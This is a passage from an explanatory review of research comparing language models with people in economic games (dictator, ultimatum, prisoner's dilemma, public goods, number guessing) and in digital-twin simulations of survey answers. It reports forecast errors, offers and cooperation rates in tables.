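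GPT-4's training data ran to 2021, so it could have included the results of many of these experiments. But for studies available before 2021, GPT-4 still predicted that people would give 39.9% when they gave 29.2%, an error nearly as large as in the full set. It did no better on experiments from English-speaking countries, where it predicted 42.9% and people gave 30.7%. The error had no statistically significant relation to the length of the instructions, the number of citations or whether the participants were students. GPT-4's predictions seem to reflect a general pattern of how people behave in this game rather than memorized results.

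### Whether the scoring created the error

Dividing broad groups evenly could distort the forecasts. The preprint prints two of GPT-4's replies, which make it possible to check.

In one game, an American dictator had ten $1 bills. GPT-4 predicted that out of 1,000 people, 200 would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. The scoring rule divides the 300 evenly among those leaving 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the money, so each of these amounts gets 7.5% of the people. It divides the 100 the same way among 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so each gets 2.5%. The equal split should get 35%.

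The preprint records 13 values for this reply, although there are 11 steps. The values add up to 75% and none of them is 35%, so the 350 equal splitters appear to be missing. Under the scoring rule, the reply implies average giving of 37.5%, but the preprint's table lists a forecast of 43.2% for the study that the instructions came from.

This may be only a misprint in the example. But if the same error affected the data, GPT-4 would appear to predict fewer equal splits than it did. The published abstract lacks the statement about inequality, which would be consistent with such a correction but does not prove one.

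The other reply shows that the rule can flatten the peak at half even without a slip, though the average changes little. A Finnish dictator had €16, and GPT-4 predicted that 250 of 1,000 people would give between €5 and €9, which it described as about half. The researchers spread these people over four steps, so only 6.25% ended up at exactly half. Moving all 250 to an equal split would quadruple that share but raise the average forecast by only about 1 point.

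The scoring could also overstate the giving that GPT-4 predicted. In the American reply, it counts the 100 people who leave "more than half" as leaving 75% on average. If the correct reading is only 60%, the scoring adds 1.5 points to the forecast of average giving, which is small next to the 12-point overestimate. When Capraro and colleagues excluded the 11 experiments whose replies were hardest to convert, the gap was slightly larger, with a forecast of 43.5% against actual giving of 30.5%.

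Both printed replies predict that only 5% of people would give everything, fewer than the 8.5% who did. The 21.6% average must therefore come from much higher forecasts in other experiments.

### Changing only the verb

The six games with two options avoid the scoring problem, since there is nothing to spread. Capraro and Vanzo ran them in 2019 to see how language affects altruism. The money was the same in every version, and only the verb for the dictator's action changed. The altruistic choice is to give everything when the verb is "give", and to leave the other player's money alone when it is "steal". Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for eight forecasts of each version and averaged them.

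| Verb | People choosing altruistically | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that people are reluctant to "steal". It missed the unusually low figure for "boost", but it put the other five verbs in the right order, and the rank correlation over all six is 0.83. Its forecasts of how many people give up everything were still about 25 points too high on average, and the researchers' treatment of broad answers cannot explain the error here.

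Language has similar effects in other games. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". In the ultimatum game, responders refused low offers more often when the instructions called this rejecting the offer than when they called it reducing the proposer's payoff.

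The review proposes that people weigh the money against how good or bad an action sounds. To test this, the researchers took 61 versions of the dictator game from 12 articles and had GPT-4 rate three actions in the words of the original instructions. The scale ran from 1, very negative, to 7, very positive, and GPT-4 had to estimate the average answer of 1,000 people in the relevant country. From the ratings they calculated how much better generosity sounds than selfishness:

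- if giving everything is rated no higher than giving half, ΔS = S_half − S_zero
- otherwise, ΔS = (S_all + S_half) / 2 − S_zero

S_zero, S_half and S_all are the ratings for keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. The formula has two cases because giving everything costs the dictator more than giving half, so a person who cares only about money and wording has no reason to give everything unless it sounds better than giving half. With invented ratings of 3, 5 and 6 for the three actions, giving everything sounds best, and ΔS is (5 + 6)/2 − 3 = 2.5. The researchers expected more generosity where ΔS was larger, and they report that the ratings helped to explain choices that the payoffs alone could not.

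So GPT-4 can predict to some extent which words make people more generous, and the results for "steal" also support this. But its predictions of how strongly people respond are inaccurate.

#### Telling people what is appropriate

Sixteen experiments by Kuang and Bicchieri in the preprint's table show this especially well. They studied how normative expressions such as "should", "appropriate" and "the right thing" affect giving. They ran a control condition, eight versions with what the table calls an indirect injunction, and seven that presented a social norm. The averages of the table's entries are below.

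| Version | People gave | GPT-4's forecast | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.8% | 41.2% | +12.4 |
| Indirect injunction (8 versions) | 34.7% | 51.8% | +17.1 |
| Social norm (7 versions) | 27.2% | 71.7% | +44.5 |

People gave slightly less in the social norm versions than in the control, but GPT-4 predicted they would give 30 points more. It appears to have treated a statement about what people approve of as good evidence of what they would do, which the statement was not in this experiment.

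These 16 experiments make up about a sixth of the standard games in the table but account for 40% of the total overestimate. Without them, GPT-4 still overestimates giving, but its average error falls from about 12 points to 9. The size of the overestimate therefore depends a good deal on how many of the instructions mention norms, and a different selection of experiments could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller figure. Because all 16 come from one article, they may also share some other feature that contributed to the error.

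### When the dictator can also take

When the rules also let dictators take money from the other player, fewer of them give anything and fewer split the money equally. GPT-4 predicted both changes. Its forecast for the share who give something fell from 77.4% in the standard games to 55.5%, and for the share who split equally from 23.6% to 8.5%.

GPT-4 underestimated how much people would take in dictator games that allowed taking. It predicted an average gift of +17.6%, but the human average was −16.7%, where a negative number means that dictators took more than they gave. Its average error was therefore about 34 points, nearly three times as large as in the standard game.

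The preprint's figures for a well-known experiment by the economist John List show where the forecasts failed.

| Version | People's average gift | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No taking | 26.6% | 41.5% |
| May take up to $1 | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| May take up to $5 | −49.6% | 32.0% |
| May take, and players earned the money | −20.0% | 8.3% |

Allowing dictators to take $1 from the other player made them less generous, as GPT-4 predicted. When they could take $5, dictators on average took a large amount instead of giving, but GPT-4 predicted more generosity than in the $1 case. GPT-4 may have learned that the option to take money reduces generosity, but it did not apply this consistently.

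### What people expect of one another

GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote, so its optimism could reflect what people believe. In *Humans expect generosity*, Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017) asked 205 people in Spain and Mexico to guess how much dictators would give, and collected 255 guesses. Some people guessed what they were about to receive, some guessed what a stranger would receive, and some were dictators guessing what other dictators would give. In the Spanish laboratory sessions, dictators divided €10, and guessers earned €5 for a correct guess and €1 for a guess that was off by €1.

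The most common guess was an equal split. About 60% of participants expected a gift of at least 4 out of 10, and in five of the six conditions the median guess was 4. Very few expected more than half, and in most conditions only about 10–15% expected nothing.

GPT-4's average forecast of 42.4% is close to this median guess of 40%, so GPT-4 may have learned a common belief about generosity instead of the experimental results. GPT-4 also overestimated how many people would give everything. Human guessers seldom predicted such gifts, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned that part of its forecast from ordinary expectations.

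However, in four of the six conditions Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested, participants' guesses did not differ significantly from what the dictators gave. Participants overestimated gifts only when the stakes were high or the dictators were absent, conditions in which dictators were more selfish but expectations hardly changed. An expectation of about 40% was therefore roughly right for some groups of Spanish students, but would be too high for the average experiment in the benchmark. GPT-4's forecasts varied widely between experiments, but the variation had little relation to how much people actually gave.

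The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-4 described a whole population, while each participant guessed a single gift. A person who guesses an equal split may well believe that many dictators keep everything.

Even this interpretation is a little hard to reconcile with the payment rule. Suppose a guesser knew the distribution in the 41 experiments, where 34.7% of dictators gave nothing and 25.9% gave half. Guessing that a dictator gave nothing would earn at least 0.347 × €5, or €1.74, on average. Guessing half would earn at most €1.60, and only if every dictator who gave something other than nothing, half or everything had missed an equal split by just €1. Someone who guessed half to earn the most money must therefore have expected more generosity than these experiments found.

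Dictators also tended to guess that others gave about as much as they had given themselves. Half guessed exactly the same amount, and another 20% guessed less. The experiment cannot show whether people assumed that others resembled them or chose their own gifts to match what they thought was normal.

The psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued in 1998 that people overestimate how strongly self-interest influences others. This can be reconciled with the dictator results, because someone might expect most people to share a windfall and still exaggerate how much a payment would change their behavior. The dictator game has no such payment to vary, so its results provide little evidence about that second belief. Still, a general human tendency to expect generosity is too simple an explanation for GPT-4's error.

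Moral approval might explain more of why GPT-4 forecasts too many people giving everything away. In GPT-4's ratings for the review of game wording, giving everything scored about as high on average as giving half, and keeping everything scored lower. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people asked about social norms rated an equal split highest, whether the dictator was a person or a language model. If GPT-4 bases its forecasts partly on how good an action sounds, its own ratings would give little basis for predicting that fewer people will give everything than give half.

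That explanation remains a conjecture. A person may see giving away everything as very positive without considering it appropriate, so the two sets of ratings measure slightly different judgments. GPT-4's ratings also covered only some of the experiments in the forecasting benchmark.

### Newer models

A broader test suggests that models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe human play more accurately, although it uses different data. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew on games that tens of thousands of people had played on MobLab, an online platform for economic experiments. In one part, they asked 17 models to state the full distribution of people's choices, much as Capraro and colleagues had asked GPT-4.

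They scored each forecast by Wasserstein distance, the average distance its choices would have to move to match the human distribution. Every game was put on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model predicts that everyone gives 42% and everyone actually gives 30%, the distance is 12. The table shows the average over nine roles in seven games, including the dictator game.

| Model | Distance from the human distribution |
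|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 |

When Huang and colleagues drew new random samples from the human choices, the samples differed from the original distribution by 2.0 on average, so a model can't reasonably be expected to score lower than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much closer to people than Qwen3-4B but still had room to improve.

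The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages, so Gemini's forecasts of average behavior were wrong by at most 5.4 points, averaged over the nine roles. This is less than half of GPT-4's error in the dictator benchmark. The comparison is only suggestive, because averaging over nine roles could hide a large error in the dictator game. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the error, so the forecasts could still be too generous.

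Some of the improvement may come from newer models having trained on the MobLab records, which have been public since 2024, or on articles about them. GPT-4's failure on older studies shows that access to published results doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, but a large public dataset with a simple summary is easier to learn from than dozens of separate experiments.

The same models did much worse when Huang and colleagues had them choose for themselves and collected their answers into a distribution. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models were the same distance from people, 25.8, as they would be if each had given the same answer every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance over all nine roles rose from 5.4 when forecasting to 21.3 when choosing. A model can therefore predict fairly accurately how a population divides its money without reproducing that variety in its own choices.

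## Models taking the human part in bargaining, cooperation and guessing games

Most studies of language models and economic games have the models play or simulate players rather than predict what people will do. GPT-4 overestimated, on average, how much people give in dictator games. When models play, some are also more generous than people, but others offer far less.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

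Araujo and Uhlig had six models propose how to split $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The responder was either a person or another AI, and the model proposed either for itself or as an adviser to a human user. The prompts explained the rules in a few sentences and did not ask the model to imitate anyone. The researchers ran each combination 50 times.

| Model | Average offer | Change with each tenfold rise in the stake (points) |
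|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 |

People offer about 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. Araujo and Uhlig describe offers above half as the "altruistic" mode. They suspect this mode comes from post-training, which rewards polite and helpful answers, but they did not compare the models with their base versions.

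Llama 3.3's offers averaged 44.1%, which looks human, but they differed widely depending on the model's role. According to the researchers' regression for a $10 stake and an AI responder, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person.

GPT-5 mini came closest to the equilibrium. One of its explanations was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so an offer of 1% was best. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that human responders refuse offers below 25%. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini lost about 60% of what it could have earned when it made offers to a person on its own behalf.

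How much people offer also depends on the circumstances. Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with villagers in northeast India who had played for between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The villagers offered only 19% on average, perhaps partly because of the instructions. The original experimenters wanted to see how responders react to low offers, so they told proposers that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most if the responder cared only about money.

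The models received the same instructions, after an opening line that told them to respond as if they were human. The study is therefore closer to simulating an unspecified person than to having the models play as themselves. The models also played a dictator version with similar wording.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
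| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Four models were consistently more generous than the villagers, two were consistently less generous, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offered share declined steadily.

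These results don't support a general claim that models are more generous or more selfish than people. Even two models from the same company, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, erred in opposite directions. The ten models averaged 24%, fairly close to the villagers' 19%, but only two came within 5 points of the human figure.

How generous the models seem also depends on the human baseline. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were far more generous than the villagers, but their offers were within about 6 percentage points of the 40% that people offer in most experiments. They may have reproduced the usual human offer without adjusting for instructions that encouraged a lower one. However, only one of twelve models matched the usual offer in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026).

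### Cooperation with the same partner and with strangers

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish player can score more by cooperating. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gains a player 1 point in that round. But if the partner then defects in every later round, the player can earn at most 1 point per round instead of 3. The partner can't retaliate this way if everyone gets a new partner each round.

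In an experiment with these payoffs, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave the same game to five small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, and Falcon's stayed above 87% in both versions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

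Most of these models therefore cooperated too much and did not become more cautious with strangers. But the evidence is weak. Gao and Raffo did not repeat the 100-round runs, and the models had to answer with a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow. In every prompt, blue meant cooperation and came first, so a model that always chose the first option would look perfectly cooperative.

#### A model that departs from equilibrium as people do

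Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also played the 121 one-round games from the Barcelona festival, with very different results. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had each model play every game 20 times and calculated how often it cooperated. They compared these rates with the human rates and the Nash equilibrium, using the Pearson correlation and the mean squared difference across games.

| Choices | Correlation with people | Squared difference from people | Correlation with equilibrium | Squared difference from equilibrium |
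|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 | 0.089 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 | 0.182 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | 0.096 | – | – |

Llama matched people better than the equilibrium did, so it must have reproduced some of the human departures from it. One such departure is defecting in games where cooperation is always the better choice. Suppose two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 8 and the defector earns 9. Cooperating then earns 10 instead of 9 if the other player cooperates, and 8 instead of 5 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about their own points should therefore cooperate, but a lone cooperator ends up one point behind the other player.

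About 30% of the festival visitors fitted a pattern of cooperating only in games where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector. Llama also cooperated most in these games, even though, according to the prompt, only a player's own points counted.

The match depended heavily on how the researchers collected the answers. When Llama had to reply with a single label, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared when Llama followed a series of reasoning steps in a long answer and a second model removed the logically faulty answers. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had the human results while developing this procedure, so the close match may partly result from tuning. They also generated predictions for 320 games that people had not played and preregistered an experiment to test them.

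Differences in method may explain why Qwen looked like an unconditional cooperator in one study and an equilibrium player in the other. Cera Palatsi and colleagues assigned the labels at random and let the models reason, while Gao and Raffo did neither. The games also differed, and cooperation can be sensible over 100 rounds but not in a single prisoner's dilemma.

#### Large differences between developers

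Even the model that behaves most like people can cooperate less than they do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), nine open models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 625 players, each paired with four neighbors. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, but it cooperated 29.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for people. Individual cooperation rates also varied less among its copies, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, compared with 17.0 for people.

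Differences between companies' models can be much larger than this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The models behaved much more alike in competitive games such as number guessing.

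Surveys of the literature can make the results look more uniform. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates results from fifteen studies that compare models with people, many of them using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In most, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Teo proposes that human choices consist of the textbook solution plus a deviation caused by limited reasoning, and that models reproduce only the textbook solution because it is in their training data.

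This could explain why models guess low in the number-guessing game, but not why they are generous. The textbook offer in the ultimatum game is close to zero, so a model that offers 45% is further from it than most people are.

### How reasoning changes cooperation

Researchers have studied the effect of reasoning mainly in the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. In a common version, four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but earns the group as a whole a net 0.6.

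Each player ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute fully gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Contributing nothing is the rational choice in a single round. People usually start by contributing about half, then contribute less as the rounds go on.

In ordinary play, language models usually don't show this decline, which tends to occur in human groups. Of the twelve models in the benchmark, eleven had complete results for the game. Seven of these contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. When people can pay to punish low contributors, contributions rise, but final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which the benchmark allowed this comparison.

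Reasoning often reduces this cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning made models less willing to cooperate and to punish those who broke a norm. Groups that included OpenAI's reasoning model o1 earned less in total. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result in a public goods game where players could join an institution that imposed penalties. Conventional models almost never kept their tokens while others contributed, but reasoning models did so far more often and earned less as a result.

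Reasoning had a similar effect on gambles, where it moved models toward expected value. In a public goods game, working out one's own best choice leads to contributing nothing, but in other games the same calculation can favor cooperation.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. One type of partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The other exploited cooperative players, cooperating just enough to keep them interested. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and facial expressions, following an earlier experiment with people.

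Partial eta squared measures each factor's influence from 0 to 1, as the share of variation the factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The partner's strategy scored 0.96 for Claude 3.5, 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.18 for people, so all three models adapted to how the partner played more consistently than people did.

The newer reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 focused even more on strategy and reputation. They also cooperated almost every time in a control game where cooperating was always the better choice. The older models did not, which suggests some of their failures to cooperate came from misinterpreting the payoffs. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection can no longer be punished, some reasoning models defected and others kept cooperating.

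These studies suggest that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives, rather than simply more selfish. Models from different developers still behave differently when they reason, and reasoning does not necessarily make them more like people.

### What a generous move reveals

A model's generous gift in the dictator game may reflect its post-training rather than its prediction of what people would give. In BehaviorBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast human choices far better than it reproduced them.

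Offers in the ultimatum game are harder to interpret because a proposer may want to be fair, fear rejection, or both. Models often mention rejection, and Araujo and Uhlig found that many explanations described a generous offer as the safest way to get any money at all. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. Taken literally, this advice implies a belief that the AI is extremely demanding.

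But the researchers warn that such explanations may not be the real reason for the offer. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder. When two AIs split $10, their regressions put Llama 3.3's minimum at about 2% and its offer at about 92%. If Llama 3.3 predicted that another model would behave as it would, it could have offered far less.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite mismatch in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. It apparently had a reasonable description of human behavior, but its offers were usually much closer to the equilibrium. One of its chains of reasoning included the observation that proposers in many experiments offer around 30–40% to avoid rejection. Yet its most common offer was a single rupee, despite the instruction to respond as if it were human.

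A proposer who worries about rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, as in the dictator game, where the responder cannot. Five of the ten models gave more in the dictator game. The models' predictions of how people react to unfair offers cannot explain this pattern.

Cooperation raises the same problem. A model may cooperate because it expects its partner to do so, or because it would cooperate with anyone. In Gao and Raffo's study, Qwen and its partner both cooperated every time, so Qwen earned 300 points over 100 rounds, compared with an average of 212 for people with fixed partners. This result is weak evidence of how Qwen would expect a human partner to behave.

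### Guessing how far other people reason

The number-guessing game provides better evidence about beliefs, because fairness plays no part in it and a good guess depends on what the others will choose. Economists describe players by how many steps they reason, an approach called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks a number without thinking about the others, so such players average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on:

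- level 0: 50
- level 1: 2/3 × 50 = 33.3
- level 2: 2/3 × 33.3 = 22.2
- level 3: 2/3 × 22.2 = 14.8
- level k: 50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 but never reach it. A tenth-level player would still choose 0.9. Players do best by reasoning one level above the others, not at the highest possible level.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked five models for 50 guesses in each of 16 versions of the game. In one version, 18 players tried to guess two thirds of the average, and the prompt described the opponents as undergraduates. The models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, while real students had averaged 36.7. The researchers conclude that the models played in a more sophisticated way than people.

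A guess below the human average is not necessarily a mistake, though. If the other 17 players average 36.7, the best guess is about 24. One can also work backward from a guess to the average that would justify it. If g is the player's own guess and m is the average expected from the other 17, then g is a good choice when

g = 2/3 × (17m + g) / 18

Solving for m gives m = 26g/17, or about 1.53 times the guess. When the target is half the average, m = 35g/17, or about 2.06 times the guess. The table applies these formulas to the two versions Nagel ran with students.

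| Player | Guess, target two thirds | Implied average of the others | Guess, target half | Implied average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 34.0 | 19.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.7 | 20.4 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24.8 | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Students | 36.7 | 56.2 | 27.1 | 55.7 |

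The implied averages should be close to the students' actual averages, 36.7 in the first version and 27.1 in the second. Llama 4 Maverick severely idealized the students, playing as if they would almost reach the equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a smaller error of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 overestimated the students' reasoning in the first version but was almost exactly right in the second. The two GPT models were nearly right in the first version and underestimated the students' reasoning in the second.

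The students' own guesses would make sense if they expected the others to average about 56, well above the true average. Alekseenko and colleagues are therefore right that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But not every model overestimates people, since some only avoid the human mistake of underestimating others.

These calculations assume that the model is trying to win. The prompt also described it as a member of the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. If the model took this as an instruction to imitate a student, the right answer would have been 36.7, and GPT-4o's guess of 22.0 was almost 15 points too low, though it may still have been a good move in the game. In *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers told PsyPost that AI decisions "should not be interpreted as direct predictions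 of human behavior".

#### When the model knows its opponents

All five models changed their guesses when the prompt described different opponents. Some versions of the prompt mentioned the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. The table shows average guesses in groups of 18 or 24 when the target was two thirds of the average.

| Opponents | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | People |
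|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reflection scores | 23.9 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | – |
| High reflection scores | 19.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| First-year economics students | 23.7 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 29.3 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 21.6 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 19.0 |

Every model guessed lower against more capable opponents, as people do. Llama's guesses varied especially widely. It guessed 2.8 against undergraduates from various faculties but 15.9 against first-year economics students. It could evidently reason about less sophisticated players but did not do so for every group of students. Similarly, GPT-4o's forecasts for gambles became less rational when the prompt described a monkey.

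Telling a model that its opponents are experts can also mislead it. Llama's guess of 0.7 makes sense only if conference audiences average about 1, but they averaged 19. People who know the equilibrium also know that others may not play it, and Llama's guess doesn't seem to account for this.

#### Reasons to doubt that guesses reveal beliefs

In the two-player version, the models did not always choose the best reply to an opponent. With two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose. If the other player chooses 30, for example, the average is 15 and two thirds of it is 10, which is closer to 0 than to 30.

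Against first-year students, the five models still guessed between 18.7 and 26.0 on average, which no belief about the opponent can justify. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 500 explanations, and it found none that identified 0 as the safe choice. Most people missed it too in the original experiment, where only 10% of students and 37% of conference audiences chose 0. The models seem to have applied the familiar steps from the larger game without checking whether they still made sense.

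Rewording the prompt could also change a guess considerably. When the researchers replaced parts of it with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5. By the earlier calculation, its implied belief about the other students rose from 34 to 51, although nothing about the students had changed. The order of the models and their response to stronger opponents were more stable than the individual guesses.

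Less capable models often guess too high. Across five sizes of older Llama models, the average guess in this game fell from 53.0 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 17.7 for the largest, with 405 billion. The 3-billion version came closest to the students, at 38.7, and the 70-billion version was nearly as close, at 34.1. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) also reports agents that reasoned less deeply than people, at levels 0 to 1.

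People tend to expect more rational play from these models than from other people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants in a guessing game chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against people. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both guessed 50.

#### Models with a fixed depth of reasoning

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo tests whether a model works out how deeply to reason in each situation or reuses a depth it learned in training. The experiments used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model mostly guessed one or two numbers, while human guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. Guesses generally fell as the models grew, except that the largest model chose about 44.4 almost every time.

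That number equals 100 × (2/3)², the result of two steps of reasoning that start from 100 instead of 50. A player who reasons this way rules out guesses that are too high but doesn't estimate what the others will choose. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, spread the guesses more widely around the same number but didn't add the missing levels of reasoning.

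A ten-round public goods game provides stronger evidence for a fixed depth. Teo first told the models how much the others would contribute on average and asked how much they would contribute. For each extra token from the others, the largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, similar to the 0.5 to 0.7 tokens added by people who cooperate when others do. Despite this similarity, when the models played the game, their contributions rose slightly on average at every size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

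The largest Qwen model also kept contributing in the final round at nearly every temperature, even when the prompt identified it as the last. It contributed more, however, when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the model recognized the general type of game but did not work backward from the final round. The versions post-trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than the base models did.

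These results come from one family of fairly small models, and Teo suggests that larger models may be able to reason backward from the end. The models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study also adjusted their guesses to the opponents described in the prompt, so their depth of reasoning varied with the situation. But a model can adjust to a description and still fail to learn from play. In that case, its first guess shows its assumptions about a type of opponent, and its later moves add little information about them.

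## Digital twins compared with the people they copy

A digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's past answers and responds to new questions as that person. It allows a stricter test than the games do, because researchers can compare each of its answers with the real person's answer. It might also reduce idealization, because a long record of one person's opinions and mistakes could correct any overly flattering picture the model has of people in general.

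Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, tested this with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The questions took almost two and a half hours and covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and 16 experiments on biases in judgment. The researchers put each person's whole record into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They discouraged answers that were too good by telling the model to stay consistent with the record and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

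They then invited the same people back for 19 new sub-studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart, in the same experimental condition. The team preregistered 164 outcomes, recording in advance what it would measure.

### How close the twins came

Peng and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

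accuracy = 1 − |human answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
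|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is weak evidence that a model can tell people apart, because always choosing the midpoint of a scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along it. Giving the model a person's 500 answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014 compared with telling it nothing about the person. The answers improved the correlation more, but it was still low, at 0.20.

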